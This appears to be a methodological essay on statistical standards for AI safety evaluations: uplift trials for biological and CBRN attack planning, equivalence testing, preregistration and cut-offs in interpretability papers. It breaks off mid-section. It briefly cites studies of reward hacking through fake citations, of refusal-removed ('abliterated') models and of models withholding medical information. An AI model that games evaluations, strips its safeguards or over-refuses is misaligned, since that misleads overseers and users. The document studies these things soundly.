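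A larger trial is a much better solution. With 480 people per group, the best significance level in the third row falls to 1.3 percent, and the expected loss falls from 0.42 to 0.02.

The probability of danger matters as much as how bad each kind of error is. If the probability is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the best significance level in the third row drops from 33 percent to about 9 percent. Evaluators can rarely estimate either input to within a factor of ten, so they can't use the formula to justify a precise significance level, but they can use it to see which assumptions a conventional level requires.

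The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. OpenAI described its evaluation as a "tripwire" for caution and further testing. A false alarm then leads only to another study, so a lenient threshold for raising an alarm makes sense. If an alarm instead leads a developer to block all biology questions, many legitimate researchers lose a useful tool, which is much worse. Evaluators could use a lenient rule for the first test and a stricter one for decisions that are hard to reverse.

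### Ruling out a danger

A test that finds nothing does not show that a model is safe, even if the test is lenient. Fleming argues in *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials* that researchers establish a drug's safety by ruling out an unacceptable level of risk, and that the level they must rule out should depend on how strong the evidence is that the drug works. Failing to find an excess risk is not enough, because a small study may miss even a large one.

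Equivalence testing, which Singh applied to claims about compressed models, follows the same idea. Singh's test required the interval to stay within a margin on both sides of zero. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit matters, because making an attacker less successful is not a safety problem. Evaluators set that limit at the smallest uplift they would consider unacceptable, and they can rule out the danger only when the whole interval lies below it.

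Suppose evaluators would not accept an uplift of 10 points and observe an uplift of 4 in a version of the planning trial. The verdict depends on how many people took part.

| People per group | 95% interval for the uplift | Significantly different from zero? | Uplift of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −7 to 15 points | No | No |
| 480 | −1.5 to 9.5 points | No | Yes |
| 1,920 | 1.3 to 6.7 points | Yes | Yes |

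The smallest trial supports neither verdict. The largest shows that the model helps people, but by less than the evaluators consider unacceptable. The largest trial would look the most worrying of the three if judged only by a significance test, even though it provides the best evidence that the uplift is tolerable.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the limit, so the significance level caps the chance of clearing a dangerous model instead of the rate of false alarms, as it would in a standard test.

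The choice of test changes a developer's incentives. Suppose a model's true uplift is 10 points and evaluators clear any model that shows no significant effect. They would clear this one about 57 percent of the time with 120 people per group and about 85 percent of the time with 30, so a developer who wanted a reassuring result would do best to run a small, noisy trial. If evaluators instead used an equivalence test with a 95 percent interval, they would clear the model about 2.5 percent of the time, whatever the size of the trial.

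The drawback is that harmless models often fail to pass. With 120 people per group, a model with no effect at all would have only a 43 percent chance of passing. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 290 people per group. Evaluators who cannot recruit that many can still publish the interval, but they have to call the result inconclusive.

### What did a trial with 153 novices rule out?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Seventy-seven novices could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters, and 76 could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three laboratory tasks.

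They planned for 90 percent power with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, assuming that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without a model and 40.4 percent with one, a difference of 21.6 points. The tasks were much harder than expected. Only 5 people (6.6 percent) succeeded without a model and 4 (5.2 percent) with one. The ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.759.

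Given the success rate observed in the control group, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling, so Hong and colleagues call it underpowered. The trial still rules out the 21.6-point effect it was designed to find, because the interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the counts, runs from about −10 to 7 points.

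Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how much uplift is considered acceptable. The highest ratio in the interval, 2.62, is below both thresholds Anthropic used in 2025, an uplift of 2.8 times for acceptable risk and 5 times for significant added risk. If those thresholds applied to this outcome, the trial would rule out uplift at either level. It does not rule out a doubling. If the models had no effect and 6.6 percent of people succeeded, ruling out a doubling with 80 percent power would take about 460 people per group, six times as many as in the trial.

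Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, using a statistical model they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive. People with access also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These analyses suggest that the AI models helped a little, even though people with access did slightly worse on the main measure.

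The trial also shows how correcting for multiple tests can change whether a result counts as significant. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes, because each task measured a distinct skill and they considered a correction too conservative. On one task, among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 percent succeeded with a model and 62.5 percent without (p = 0.025). This difference is significant at the 5 percent level, but it would not be with a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks the researchers had planned to test, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125. Among all participants, the p-value for the task was 0.059, which is not significant under either rule.

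None of this rules out danger from newer models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Although much of the work was practical, 40 percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

### Four rules for uplift studies

Researchers disagree about how strict an uplift study should be. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want studies to put avoiding missed dangers first. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a much stricter rule that Amazon applied to one of its models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also favours strict tests. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based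 uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject formal tests for uplift studies.

| Source | Standard of evidence | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 5% level, lenient corrections, 95% power | Missed dangers |
| Gupta and colleagues | 5% level after correction, a gain of 10% of the scale, both in two comparisons | Mistaking noise for uplift |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | p below 0.005 for new claims | False findings that set precedents |
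| Romero-Severson and colleagues | No formal test | Understanding how the model helps |

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that strict corrections can hide real risks, so they want researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values. They also recommend an equivalence test whenever a result is not significant. Raising a study's power from 80 to 95 percent requires about two thirds more people.

They describe their approach as inverting the usual priorities, but a 5 percent significance level and 95 percent power set both error rates at 5 percent. Under the cost formula, equal error rates are best when M/F equals the odds against danger. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, those odds are 9 to 1, so equal rates are best when a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is much worse than that, evaluators should accept a higher rate of false alarms than of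 misses.

The choice of effect size matters even more than the power. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If 10 percent of people succeed without a model, about 28 people per group are enough to detect this with 95 percent power, but detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 325. A study could therefore satisfy the proposal and still be far too small to detect a doubling, even though a doubling would also double the expected harm from existing attempts.

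Their proposal also treats uplift as infinite, and deserving the highest scrutiny, when someone succeeds with the model but nobody succeeds without it. This can easily happen by chance in a small trial. If 5 percent of people can succeed unaided, a control group of 25 will have no successes 28 percent of the time.

*Principles and Guidelines* argues for a strict standard because AI evaluation is a new field, where early false positives could set bad precedents. In the planning trial, a test at a two-sided level of 0.005 would miss a true uplift of 15 points about 55 percent of the time. The strict standard is sensible for scientific claims that others will build on, but a developer deciding whether to add safeguards can reasonably act on a p-value of 0.03 without claiming to have established that the model is dangerous.

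### Amazon's two comparisons

Amazon's study had 527 participants, who wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones people had written with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups:

- Group A planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second.
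- Group B planned without the model.
- Group C planned with the model from the start.

One comparison, of Group C with Group B and Group A's first-day plans, tested whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch. The other, of Group A's plans from the two days, tested whether it helped people improve a plan. To count as material uplift, a gain on at least one score had to be significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction and equal at least 10 percent of the scale, in both comparisons.

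Requiring both comparisons to pass makes real effects easier to miss. If each has 80 percent power and they are independent, both will pass only 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The FDA uses the same example and notes that each comparison needs about 90 percent power for both to pass 80 percent of the time. The table also shows what would happen if passing either comparison were enough.

| Rule | Real effects detected, with 80% power per comparison | False alarms, with a 5% level per comparison |
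|---|---|---|
| One comparison must pass | 80% | 5% |
| Both comparisons must pass | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either comparison may pass | 96% | 9.75% |

Assuming, as before, a 10 percent chance of danger, requiring both is the best of the three rules if a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed danger is ten times as bad, accepting either is best.

Amazon's comparisons are not fully independent because both use Group A's first-day plans. If those plans happened to be poor, the model would look more helpful in both. But the overlap makes little difference. With groups of equal size and equally variable scores, the two comparisons would still both pass only about 66 percent of the time.

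Drug regulators have good reason to require success on several outcomes, because a pass means that a drug works and a strict rule protects patients from useless treatments. In Amazon's study, a pass means that a model is dangerous, so the same strictness makes a dangerous model easier to miss. An attacker may also need only one kind of help. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one domain, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions. Under a rule that requires both, a model that only helps people write plans from scratch would not count as dangerous.

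The 10 percent minimum makes the rule even stricter. If the true gain on some score were exactly 10 percent of the scale in both comparisons, each estimate would reach the minimum about half the time, and both would reach it only about a quarter of the time. A model that improved many scores would have more chances to meet the rule. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, the minimum would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have just missed it.

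Some scores were too low to show the required gain of 10 percentage points. For biological plans written with the model, technical specialists estimated the chance of delivering the weapon at 7 percent on average, so the gain would have been too small even if the chance without the model had been zero. A sevenfold rise, from 1 percent to 7 percent, would not have met the threshold.

Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon changed the model's training and updated its content filter, and the revised model no longer exceeded the limits. Gupta and colleagues also recommended investigating some signals that did not meet the rule, including improvements to existing chemical plans.

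### Where did Amazon's limits come from?

| What had to reach the limit | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on a score | 10% of the scale | No reason given |
| Share of ratings at expert level or above | 10% | Discussion with specialists |
| Share of plans for which the model gave technical instructions | 70% | Discussion with specialists |
| Estimated chance that a plan would succeed | 2% to 55%, depending on the weapon and outcome | Historical attack records |

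In all four domains, the model exceeded both limits drawn from discussions with specialists, so the limits did not distinguish between the domains. Between 19 and 69 percent of ratings were at expert level or above, and the model gave technical instructions for at least 96 percent of plans.

The limits from historical records at least have a basis that outsiders can check. Attackers used a chemical agent in 214 of 387 known plots, so Gupta and colleagues set the limit for delivering a chemical weapon at 55 percent. Eleven of the 387 plots caused at least 100 casualties, so the limit for mass casualties was 3 percent. Some other limits rest on very few cases. The radiological limit of 7 percent comes from 3 attacks in 42 plots, and the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 2.5 to 19 percent. The radiological plans scored 23 percent, which is above that interval, so the uncertainty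 does not change the verdict on them.

A more serious problem is that the historical rates and the specialists' estimates may not be comparable. For chemical plans, the lower of the two average estimates, one from technical specialists and one from operational specialists, was 11 percent for both delivery and mass casualties. In the historical records, delivery was about 19 times as common as mass casualties. The plans therefore fell far below the limit for delivery and well above the limit for mass casualties, a difference that is probably due more to how the specialists estimated probabilities than to the model.

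Past success rates also do not determine how much danger is acceptable. A plan as likely to succeed as a typical past plot is a serious threat if most past plots succeeded, but much less of one if nearly all failed. These limits apply to how often plans written with the model succeed, not to how much the model helped, so people with good plans of their own could push the result over the limit.

### The case against formal testing

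Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five used only the internet, and the other five used both the internet and ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group completed the procedure. After two attempts, three people in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group had completed it.

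The pilot was too small to measure uplift, with a 95 percent interval of about −16 to 73 points for the difference on the first attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that seeking statistical power or testing hypotheses makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. In an earlier exercise, for instance, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

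Such observations can reveal things that a success rate doesn't show, and ten people are enough to provide useful ones. Variation between people is a reason to randomise more of them and report wider intervals, but it doesn't make the average effect meaningless. The pilot paper also argues that regulators and designers do not yet need a single yes or no from uplift studies. But developers have to decide whether to release a model, and Amazon used its results for that decision.

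Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that bases sample size on how persistent an attacker is. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, about 100 people should use the model, so that researchers can detect successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. The link between giving up and succeeding is unclear, and 100 people are too few for this aim because they would have only a 63 percent chance of producing even one such success.

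## Does fixing a cut-off in advance make it trustworthy?

Any standard of evidence fails if researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the results. The usual safeguard is pre-registration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses, measurements and decision rules and store a dated copy before they collect the data.

### The case for a fixed bar

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments especially need preregistration because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can try many prompts, models and scoring rules and publish only the combination that worked. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models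 that happened to agree and present the result as robust.

McCann (2026) makes a similar case for interpretability in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. A researcher who says that part of a network performs some function can usually retreat to a weaker claim if the evidence is weak. If the researcher has set a cut-off beforehand, they have stated what counts as failure, and nobody can quietly weaken the claim when the result misses it.

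Rules fixed in advance do sometimes prevent researchers from claiming a result they would have liked. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) tested whether language models are better at restoring variable names in textbook functions than in newly written ones. The two planned tests gave p-values of 0.079 and 0.081, while a 95 percent interval from another method excluded zero. Asjad reported the question as undecided because the two tests were the ones named in the plan. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a model's stated confidence would rise when a user tried to mislead it. Confidence fell by 0.17, and the paper reports that the prediction failed.

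### McCann's four bars

McCann trained a tiny language model, with 104,448 parameters, to read sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position, the model reports the current bracket, how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann required an explanation of the model to clear four bars:

| Bar | What it measures | Limit | Mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
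| Behavioural | Average divergence between the explanation's outputs and the model's | Below 0.0001 | The explanation gives different answers |
| Parametric | Largest average squared difference in weights, after the best alignment | Below 0.001 | The explanation describes different weights |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity with its average | Above 0.99 | The answers match but the internal pathways differ |
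| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured losses when a component is removed | Above 0.99 | The pathways match but their importance differs |

The reasons for having four bars are clearer than the reasons for their values. McCann chose the behavioural limit so that doubling a test of 10,000 sequences would reveal no new disagreements, but the main test used 10 million samples. The parametric limit is supposed to be about one hundredth of a typical weight. A squared error of 0.001 means a typical error of about 0.03, which is one hundredth of a weight of around 3. McCann takes a correlation above 0.99 to mean that the explanation has identified the role of every pathway. But correlation ignores scale, so an explanation that predicted every effect at half its true size would still score 1.

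### Three bars that could not fail

McCann had planned to compile an explanation from a written program, but instead used the trained model itself as the explanation and labeled each part with a role. The parametric difference between the explanation and the model was therefore guaranteed to be zero, whether or not the labels were right.

The causal and predictive bars also passed automatically. McCann predicted each component's effect with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient of the output f along a straight path from the component's average activity a₀ to its actual activity a:

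∫₀¹ f′(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) · (a − a₀) dt = f(a) − f(a₀)

The right-hand side is the effect McCann measured by replacing a with a₀, so the prediction and the measurement are the same quantity, apart from a small error from approximating the integral in 32 steps. The correlations were 0.9996 and 0.9997.

The original plan used a different predictor, based on the gradient at a single point. Its correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 in five models, so the explanation would have failed to meet the causal bar in all of them. McCann had a good technical reason to replace the predictor, since gradients become small and noisy near the end of training. But although the limit stayed fixed at 0.99, the new measurement made it impossible for the explanation to fail the test.

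Only the behavioural bar was a real test, and the model failed it with a score of 0.000174, which is 1.74 times the limit. McCann measured this score against the correct answers, so it corresponds to a typical probability of 99.983 percent on the right answer, while the limit required 99.990 percent. Most of the error came from the nesting depth. The score is weak evidence about mechanism, because another model that solved the task equally well in a different way would get the same score.

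The plan also made this limit impossible to meet. It called for a penalty on large weights that would have kept the error at about 0.001, ten times the limit, so McCann replaced the penalty before training the final models. McCann calls this the only deviation from the plan, but the paper also describes changes to the predictor, the form of the explanation and the number of test samples.

### What happened across models?

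McCann then tested whether the explanation applied to four other models, trained from different random starting points but with the same input and output weights. This time the explanation could fail to meet the causal and predictive thresholds.

| Bar | Limit | Original model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three passed, one at 0.00019 |
| Parametric | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
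| Causal | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predictive | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

All four models failed the last three thresholds. These count as only two separate failures per model, because the causal and predictive scores came from the same calculation.

The failures led McCann to test whether the models perform similar computations in different internal coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed badly on another, but after a single rotation of the activations it worked almost as well there as on its own model.

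The parametric bar was still a poor test. A better search for the best alignment roughly halved the difference in weights, but left it more than 260 times the limit. McCann concludes that passing would require a differently built model or a different definition of the bar. The explanation could not fail the bar within one model and had little chance of passing it across models, so neither result was much evidence for or against the explanation.

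### A range that held almost no data

A cut-off fixed in advance can also turn out not to fit the data. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, studied models whose weights had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Two original models and their edited versions each made 5,400 predictions about whether a Polish share price would rise or fall, and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. Fafuła predicted that the original models would report low confidence, defined in advance as 0.45 or below, more often than the edited ones.

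At most 0.2 percent of any model's predictions, or about 11 out of 5,400, fell in that range. Neither version of Gemma reported such low confidence. The two versions of Qwen differed in the predicted direction by 0.15 percentage points, or about eight predictions. The 95 percent interval for that difference excluded zero, so it would have counted as support under a rule based on significance alone. Fafuła sensibly called the difference negligible and the prediction unconfirmed.

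After seeing the data, Fafuła also tried a limit of 0.60. With this limit, the share of low-confidence predictions in Gemma rose from 16 percent in the original to 30 percent in the edited version, the opposite of what Fafuła had predicted. Almost none of Qwen's predictions fell even in this wider range. Fafuła reports both limits and labels the second exploratory.

Looking first at a sample of the original models' answers would have exposed the problem without revealing anything about the comparison. Fafuła could then have defined low confidence as, for example, the least confident tenth of each original model's answers.

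In the same study, Fafuła had promised to settle a list of words that express doubt before the run, but did so only afterwards. The edited Gemma used 0.95 fewer uncertainty words per 100 words than the original, but 0.43 more if the list also includes concessions such as "although". Anyone choosing the list after seeing these figures could therefore decide whether the edit appeared to reduce or increase expressions of doubt.

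### Why five pairs could never reach 0.05

Asjad's main experiment tested whether language models work out variable names from the code or supply names they would have guessed anyway. A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code but gives the variables generic names, which a language model then replaces with descriptive ones. Asjad compared the model's success on ordinary decompiled code with its success on code where the generic names had been scrambled, which hides how the variables are used. The plan required a p-value below 0.05 from a two-sided signed-rank test on five pairs.

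If scrambling makes no difference, each pair is equally likely to favour either version. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of direction. The strongest possible evidence is for all five to point the same way, which happens in two of the 32 patterns:

p = 2/2⁵ = 0.0625

No result could have met the criterion, however large the effect. With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/2⁶, or about 0.031, but only if all six point the same way. If each pair had an 80 percent chance of pointing the right way, all six would do so about 26 percent of the time. Meeting a stricter level of 0.005 would require at least nine pairs.

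Asjad reported the defect, registered a larger experiment and committed to reporting any changed conclusion prominently. With 12 textbook functions and 12 new ones, two effects appeared significant (p = 0.021 and 0.034). With all 25 textbook functions and all 20 new ones, the p-values rose to 0.65 and 0.12. If Asjad had stopped at the first significant result, the paper would have reported effects that the full data do not support.

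Another limit that Asjad fixed in advance worked as intended. A tool for checking whether two pieces of code are equivalent had to give informative results for at least 20 percent of pairs. It did so for only 9.2 percent, which left three of the six hypotheses untestable. Changing a setting raised the figure to 19.3 percent, one pair short of the limit, and Asjad kept the original verdict. Trying the tool on a single function beforehand would have revealed the problem.

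### JudgeSense's limit of 0.02

*JudgeSense*, the study of how AI graders respond to reworded prompts, had a registered rule that was too easy to pass. The researchers compared a grader's agreement across two wordings with its agreement on repeats of the same wording, and the rule counted the difference as an effect if its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

Suppose a grader gives answer k with probability p<sub>k</sub> under one wording and q<sub>k</sub> under the other. Answers to different wordings agree with probability Σp<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>, while repeated answers agree with an average probability of ½(Σp<sub>k</sub>² + Σq<sub>k</sub>²). The difference is

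Σp<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub> − ½(Σp<sub>k</sub>² + Σq<sub>k</sub>²) = −½Σ(p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)²

The expected difference is negative whenever the two wordings lead to even slightly different probabilities. If a grader says "yes" 90 percent of the time under one wording and 88 percent under the other, the expected difference is −0.0004. A large enough study would find this difference statistically significant, although it is too small to matter to anyone choosing a grader. *JudgeSense* acknowledges that the hypothesis of exactly zero effect was false before any data were collected.

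The limit of 0.02 for practical importance makes a more useful test, but the researchers chose it after seeing the first grader's results. They disclose this and call the limit "declared" rather than "pre-registered". The choice of limit affects the verdict. The average losses of agreement were 0.181 for grading coherence, 0.057 for factuality, 0.045 for preference and 0.034 for relevance. The table shows which of these reliably exceed various limits, after allowing for similarities between graders from the same company. The rows for 0.01 and 0.03 follow from the published averages and standard errors.

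| Limit | Tasks that clear it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | All four |
| 0.02 | Coherence and factuality |
| 0.03 | Coherence |
| 0.05 | Coherence |

The conclusion about coherence therefore holds regardless of when the cut-off was set, but the conclusion about factuality depends on accepting a cut-off of 0.02 rather than 0.03.

Many results for individual graders were also imprecise. Of the 87 combinations of grader and task that the researchers considered readable, 36 had an estimated effect smaller than their own minimum detectable effect. *JudgeSense* calls these 36 uninformative, which is too harsh for some of them. At least 17 must have been statistically significant, because 68 of the 87 were.

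### Can both verdicts happen?

Fixing a cut-off in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the result. It does not ensure that the test can fail, that there are enough data or that the cut-off is meaningful. Four of the researchers interviewed for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) expected pre-registration to reduce the choosing of outcomes and metrics after the fact, while several doubted that it could guarantee valid results.

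Researchers can check in advance whether a rule can produce both verdicts by running the complete analysis on simulated data, with and without a large effect. If the verdict never changes, as with Asjad's five pairs, the rule can't show whether the effect is there. The equivalent check for McCann's causal and predictive thresholds is to deliberately mislabel the model's parts and see whether the explanation still passes. McCann's explanation would have passed even with the wrong labels.

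McCann did run one such check, on a decoy model whose output weights for nesting depth had been damaged. The decoy's behavioural score was 0.226, almost 1,000 times the real model's score on the same test, and its parametric score was 0.357. The behavioural and parametric cut-offs can therefore detect a damaged model, but the check does not show that any of the cut-offs can detect a wrong account of an intact one.

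A positive control can also help explain why an analysis produced no verdict. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports one planned analysis as "not evaluable". It also shows that the same procedure could produce a verdict when its conditions were met, so the problem lay in the data rather than the procedure.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, used a rule with four possible outcomes. The study measured holonomy, roughly how much a pair of directions twists when carried around a small loop in a model's activation space. Richards predicted more twisting when both directions came from active sparse autoencoder features than when one feature was inactive. The prediction would be corroborated if the 95 percent interval was entirely above a chosen minimum effect, falsified if it was entirely below, inconclusive if it included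 the minimum, and undefined if the data did not allow a fair comparison. Twisting was about 25 percent lower when both features were active, with an interval from 14 to 36 percent lower, so the prediction was falsified under the rule. A second prediction, about the order of three kinds of direction, was undefined.

Simulations cannot show where real data will fall, so researchers also need a small trial with real cases. Singh had planned to use documents of at least 2,048 tokens from a text collection, but found in a preliminary check that none of its 36,718 rows was that long. Rejoining the rows into articles produced 629 documents, of which 425 were long enough. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) added finer questions before the main test because scores in a pilot were already at their ceiling.

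Pilot data are weaker evidence if researchers use them both to set a rule and to check it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), the researchers tested their planned analysis on simulated data with known answers before registering it. Their pilot met the plan's stopping conditions in 23 instances, so they abandoned the plan and wrote a new one. None of the new plan's stopping conditions was met, but the researchers had used the same pilot data to set them.

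### Amendments and disclosure

Some plans prove unworkable, so a ban on all changes would force researchers to run tests they know are useless. Researchers can avoid this with a dated amendment that states what they changed, why, and which results they had already seen. Singh's amendment records that nobody had inspected any accuracy results. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analysis choices affect explanations of a network, the researchers kept a log to which they could only add entries, and noted in each entry whether they made the change before or after seeing the result it affected. They had also drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

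In a study of reusable document memory, Shepard distinguishes limits by when they were introduced. An amendment raised one limit before the relevant experiment ran. The ten-point tolerance was in the original registration, but Shepard decided only during the analysis to use it as the standard for a workable result. The registration also included a stricter tolerance of five points, which does not appear in the main text. Because Shepard discloses this, readers can ask whether the verdicts would hold under the five-point tolerance.

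A study that changes its registered analysis should also report the result of the original one. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures whether models withhold medical information, lists each registered test beside the one the researchers ran. For one hypothesis, they scored empty answers from GPT-5.2 as harmful omissions, although the registered plan excluded them. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).

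It also matters whether researchers check a cut-off before or after they see the result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered a plan to test 23 models and calculated that its main test would have 97.5 percent power. The researchers first tested fewer models and found no effect, then discovered that power had fallen to about 73 percent, below their own minimum of 80. They called the null result uninformative and added three of the missing models, which raised the estimated power to 83 percent. That estimate came from only 200 simulations and has an interval of 77 to 88 percent, so the larger study may still have fallen short of the minimum.

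Readers also need a way to verify the dates. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) warns that dishonest researchers could register a study they had already run, or register several versions. Depositing a copy with an independent archive makes this harder than keeping a file in the researcher's own repository, where the researcher can rewrite the history. Asjad once rewrote the history to tidy the authorship records, and published a mapping from the old entries to the new ones.

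Even an honest plan with a reliable date can specify the wrong test. Asjad's first attempt at scrambling gave each variable a new name but used it consistently, so the code's structure remained fully readable. Registering the plan did not reveal the flaw, and a full draft included a result based on this scrambling before an outside reader noticed. Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before any data exist. A reviewer could then point out that five pairs are too few while there is still time to add a sixth.

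## Should studies report the numbers and let readers draw the line?

A cut-off fixed in advance is still the researchers' choice, and many readers would have chosen a different one. If the study also reports the underlying numbers, those readers can apply their own cut-offs.

Readers have reason to use different standards, partly because the same error harms some of them more than others. In the calculation for the planning trial, the best cut-off was 12.1 points for a reader to whom a missed danger was as bad as a false alarm, and 2.5 points for one to whom it was 100 times as bad. An observed uplift of 8 points would therefore justify extra safeguards for the second reader but not the first. If the report said only that the uplift was below a cut-off of 10 points, the second reader could not tell whether to add them.

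Later researchers also need estimates that they can combine. Suppose two teams each run the planning trial and find that 42 of 120 people succeed with the model and 30 of 120 without it. Each trial has a p-value of 0.09, so both teams report no significant effect. A reader who knew only those verdicts would count two null results, but one who also had the counts could pool them to get 84 of 240 against 60 of 240, an uplift of 10 points with a p-value of 0.017 and an interval of about 2 to 18 points.

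Combined estimates are still misleading if researchers publish only the results that pass. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. Among results with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only about 90 percent of the time, because selecting significant results favours overestimates.

### The statisticians' argument against fixed lines

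In 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles on p-values, one of which was that researchers should not base a conclusion solely on which side of a cut-off the p-value falls. In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), Blakeley McShane and colleagues went further, proposing that researchers treat the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it alongside study design, data quality, earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits. The same year, the editorial of a special issue of the association's journal advised researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant".

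Amrhein, Greenland and McShane gave an example of the problem in 2019. Two studies had examined whether anti-inflammatory drugs raise the risk of an irregular heartbeat, and both estimated that the risk was 20 percent higher. The earlier study's interval ran from 9 to 33 percent higher, and the later study's ran from 3 percent lower to 48 percent higher. The later researchers therefore reported no association and said that their results contradicted the earlier study, although the two studies differed only in precision.

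The size of a p-value also carries information that a verdict discards. Patra and Jha describe a formula for the strongest support that a p-value can give to an effect over no effect, under a broad range of assumptions:

maximum support = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

This bound is about 2.5 to 1 for a p-value of 0.05, 14 to 1 for 0.005, and 6.5 to 1 for the planning trial's 0.013. After the planning trial, a reader who had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model helped should put that chance at no more than 42 percent, while a reader who started at 50 percent could go as high as 87 percent. Neither reader could calculate this if the study reported only that p was below 0.05.

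Many statisticians still defend thresholds. The association's president set up a task force, partly because many people had mistaken the 2019 editorial for official policy. In 2021 it concluded that significance tests are valuable when used properly and that thresholds can be appropriate in context. According to Patra and Jha, both sides now agree, despite their rhetoric, that thresholds can guide decisions if someone justifies them, but that researchers should report evidence on a continuous scale. Safety evaluations often need both, because the developer has to make a decision and outsiders want to know how strong the evidence is.

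### Eight standards applied to one trial

The table applies eight plausible standards to the planning trial, in which 40 percent of people succeeded with the model and 25 percent without it.

| Standard | Planning trial | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 0.013 | Yes |
| p below 0.0125 (0.05 corrected for four outcomes) | 0.013 | No |
| p below 0.005 | 0.013 | No |
| Ratio of at least 1.5 | 1.6 | Yes |
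| Ratio of at least 2 | 1.6 | No |
| Estimated uplift of at least 10 points | 15 points | Yes |
| Whole 95% interval above 10 points | 3 to 27 points | No |
| Whole 95% interval below 20 points | 3 to 27 points | No |

The trial meets three of the eight standards. It does not establish an uplift of 10 points or rule out one of 20, so it proves neither danger nor safety. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 2.3, so the true ratio could be on either side of 1.5 or of 2.

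Whether the second row meets the standard depends on the formula used to estimate the spread. The p-value of 0.013 comes from a formula that pools the two groups. Another common formula estimates the spread separately in each group and gives 0.012, which would meet the standard. A reader who sees both p-values would treat them as the same result.

Readers can calculate every row from the number of people and the number of successes in each of the two groups. If a report gave only "a significant uplift (p < 0.05)", they could fill in just the first row.

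### Pass marks for feature explanations

Some interpretability papers vary their own cut-offs and report what happens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that explains sparse autoencoder features. The agent describes what text activates a feature, which tokens the feature promotes, and how the two relate. One feature, for example, responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. An explanation has to reach three pass marks:

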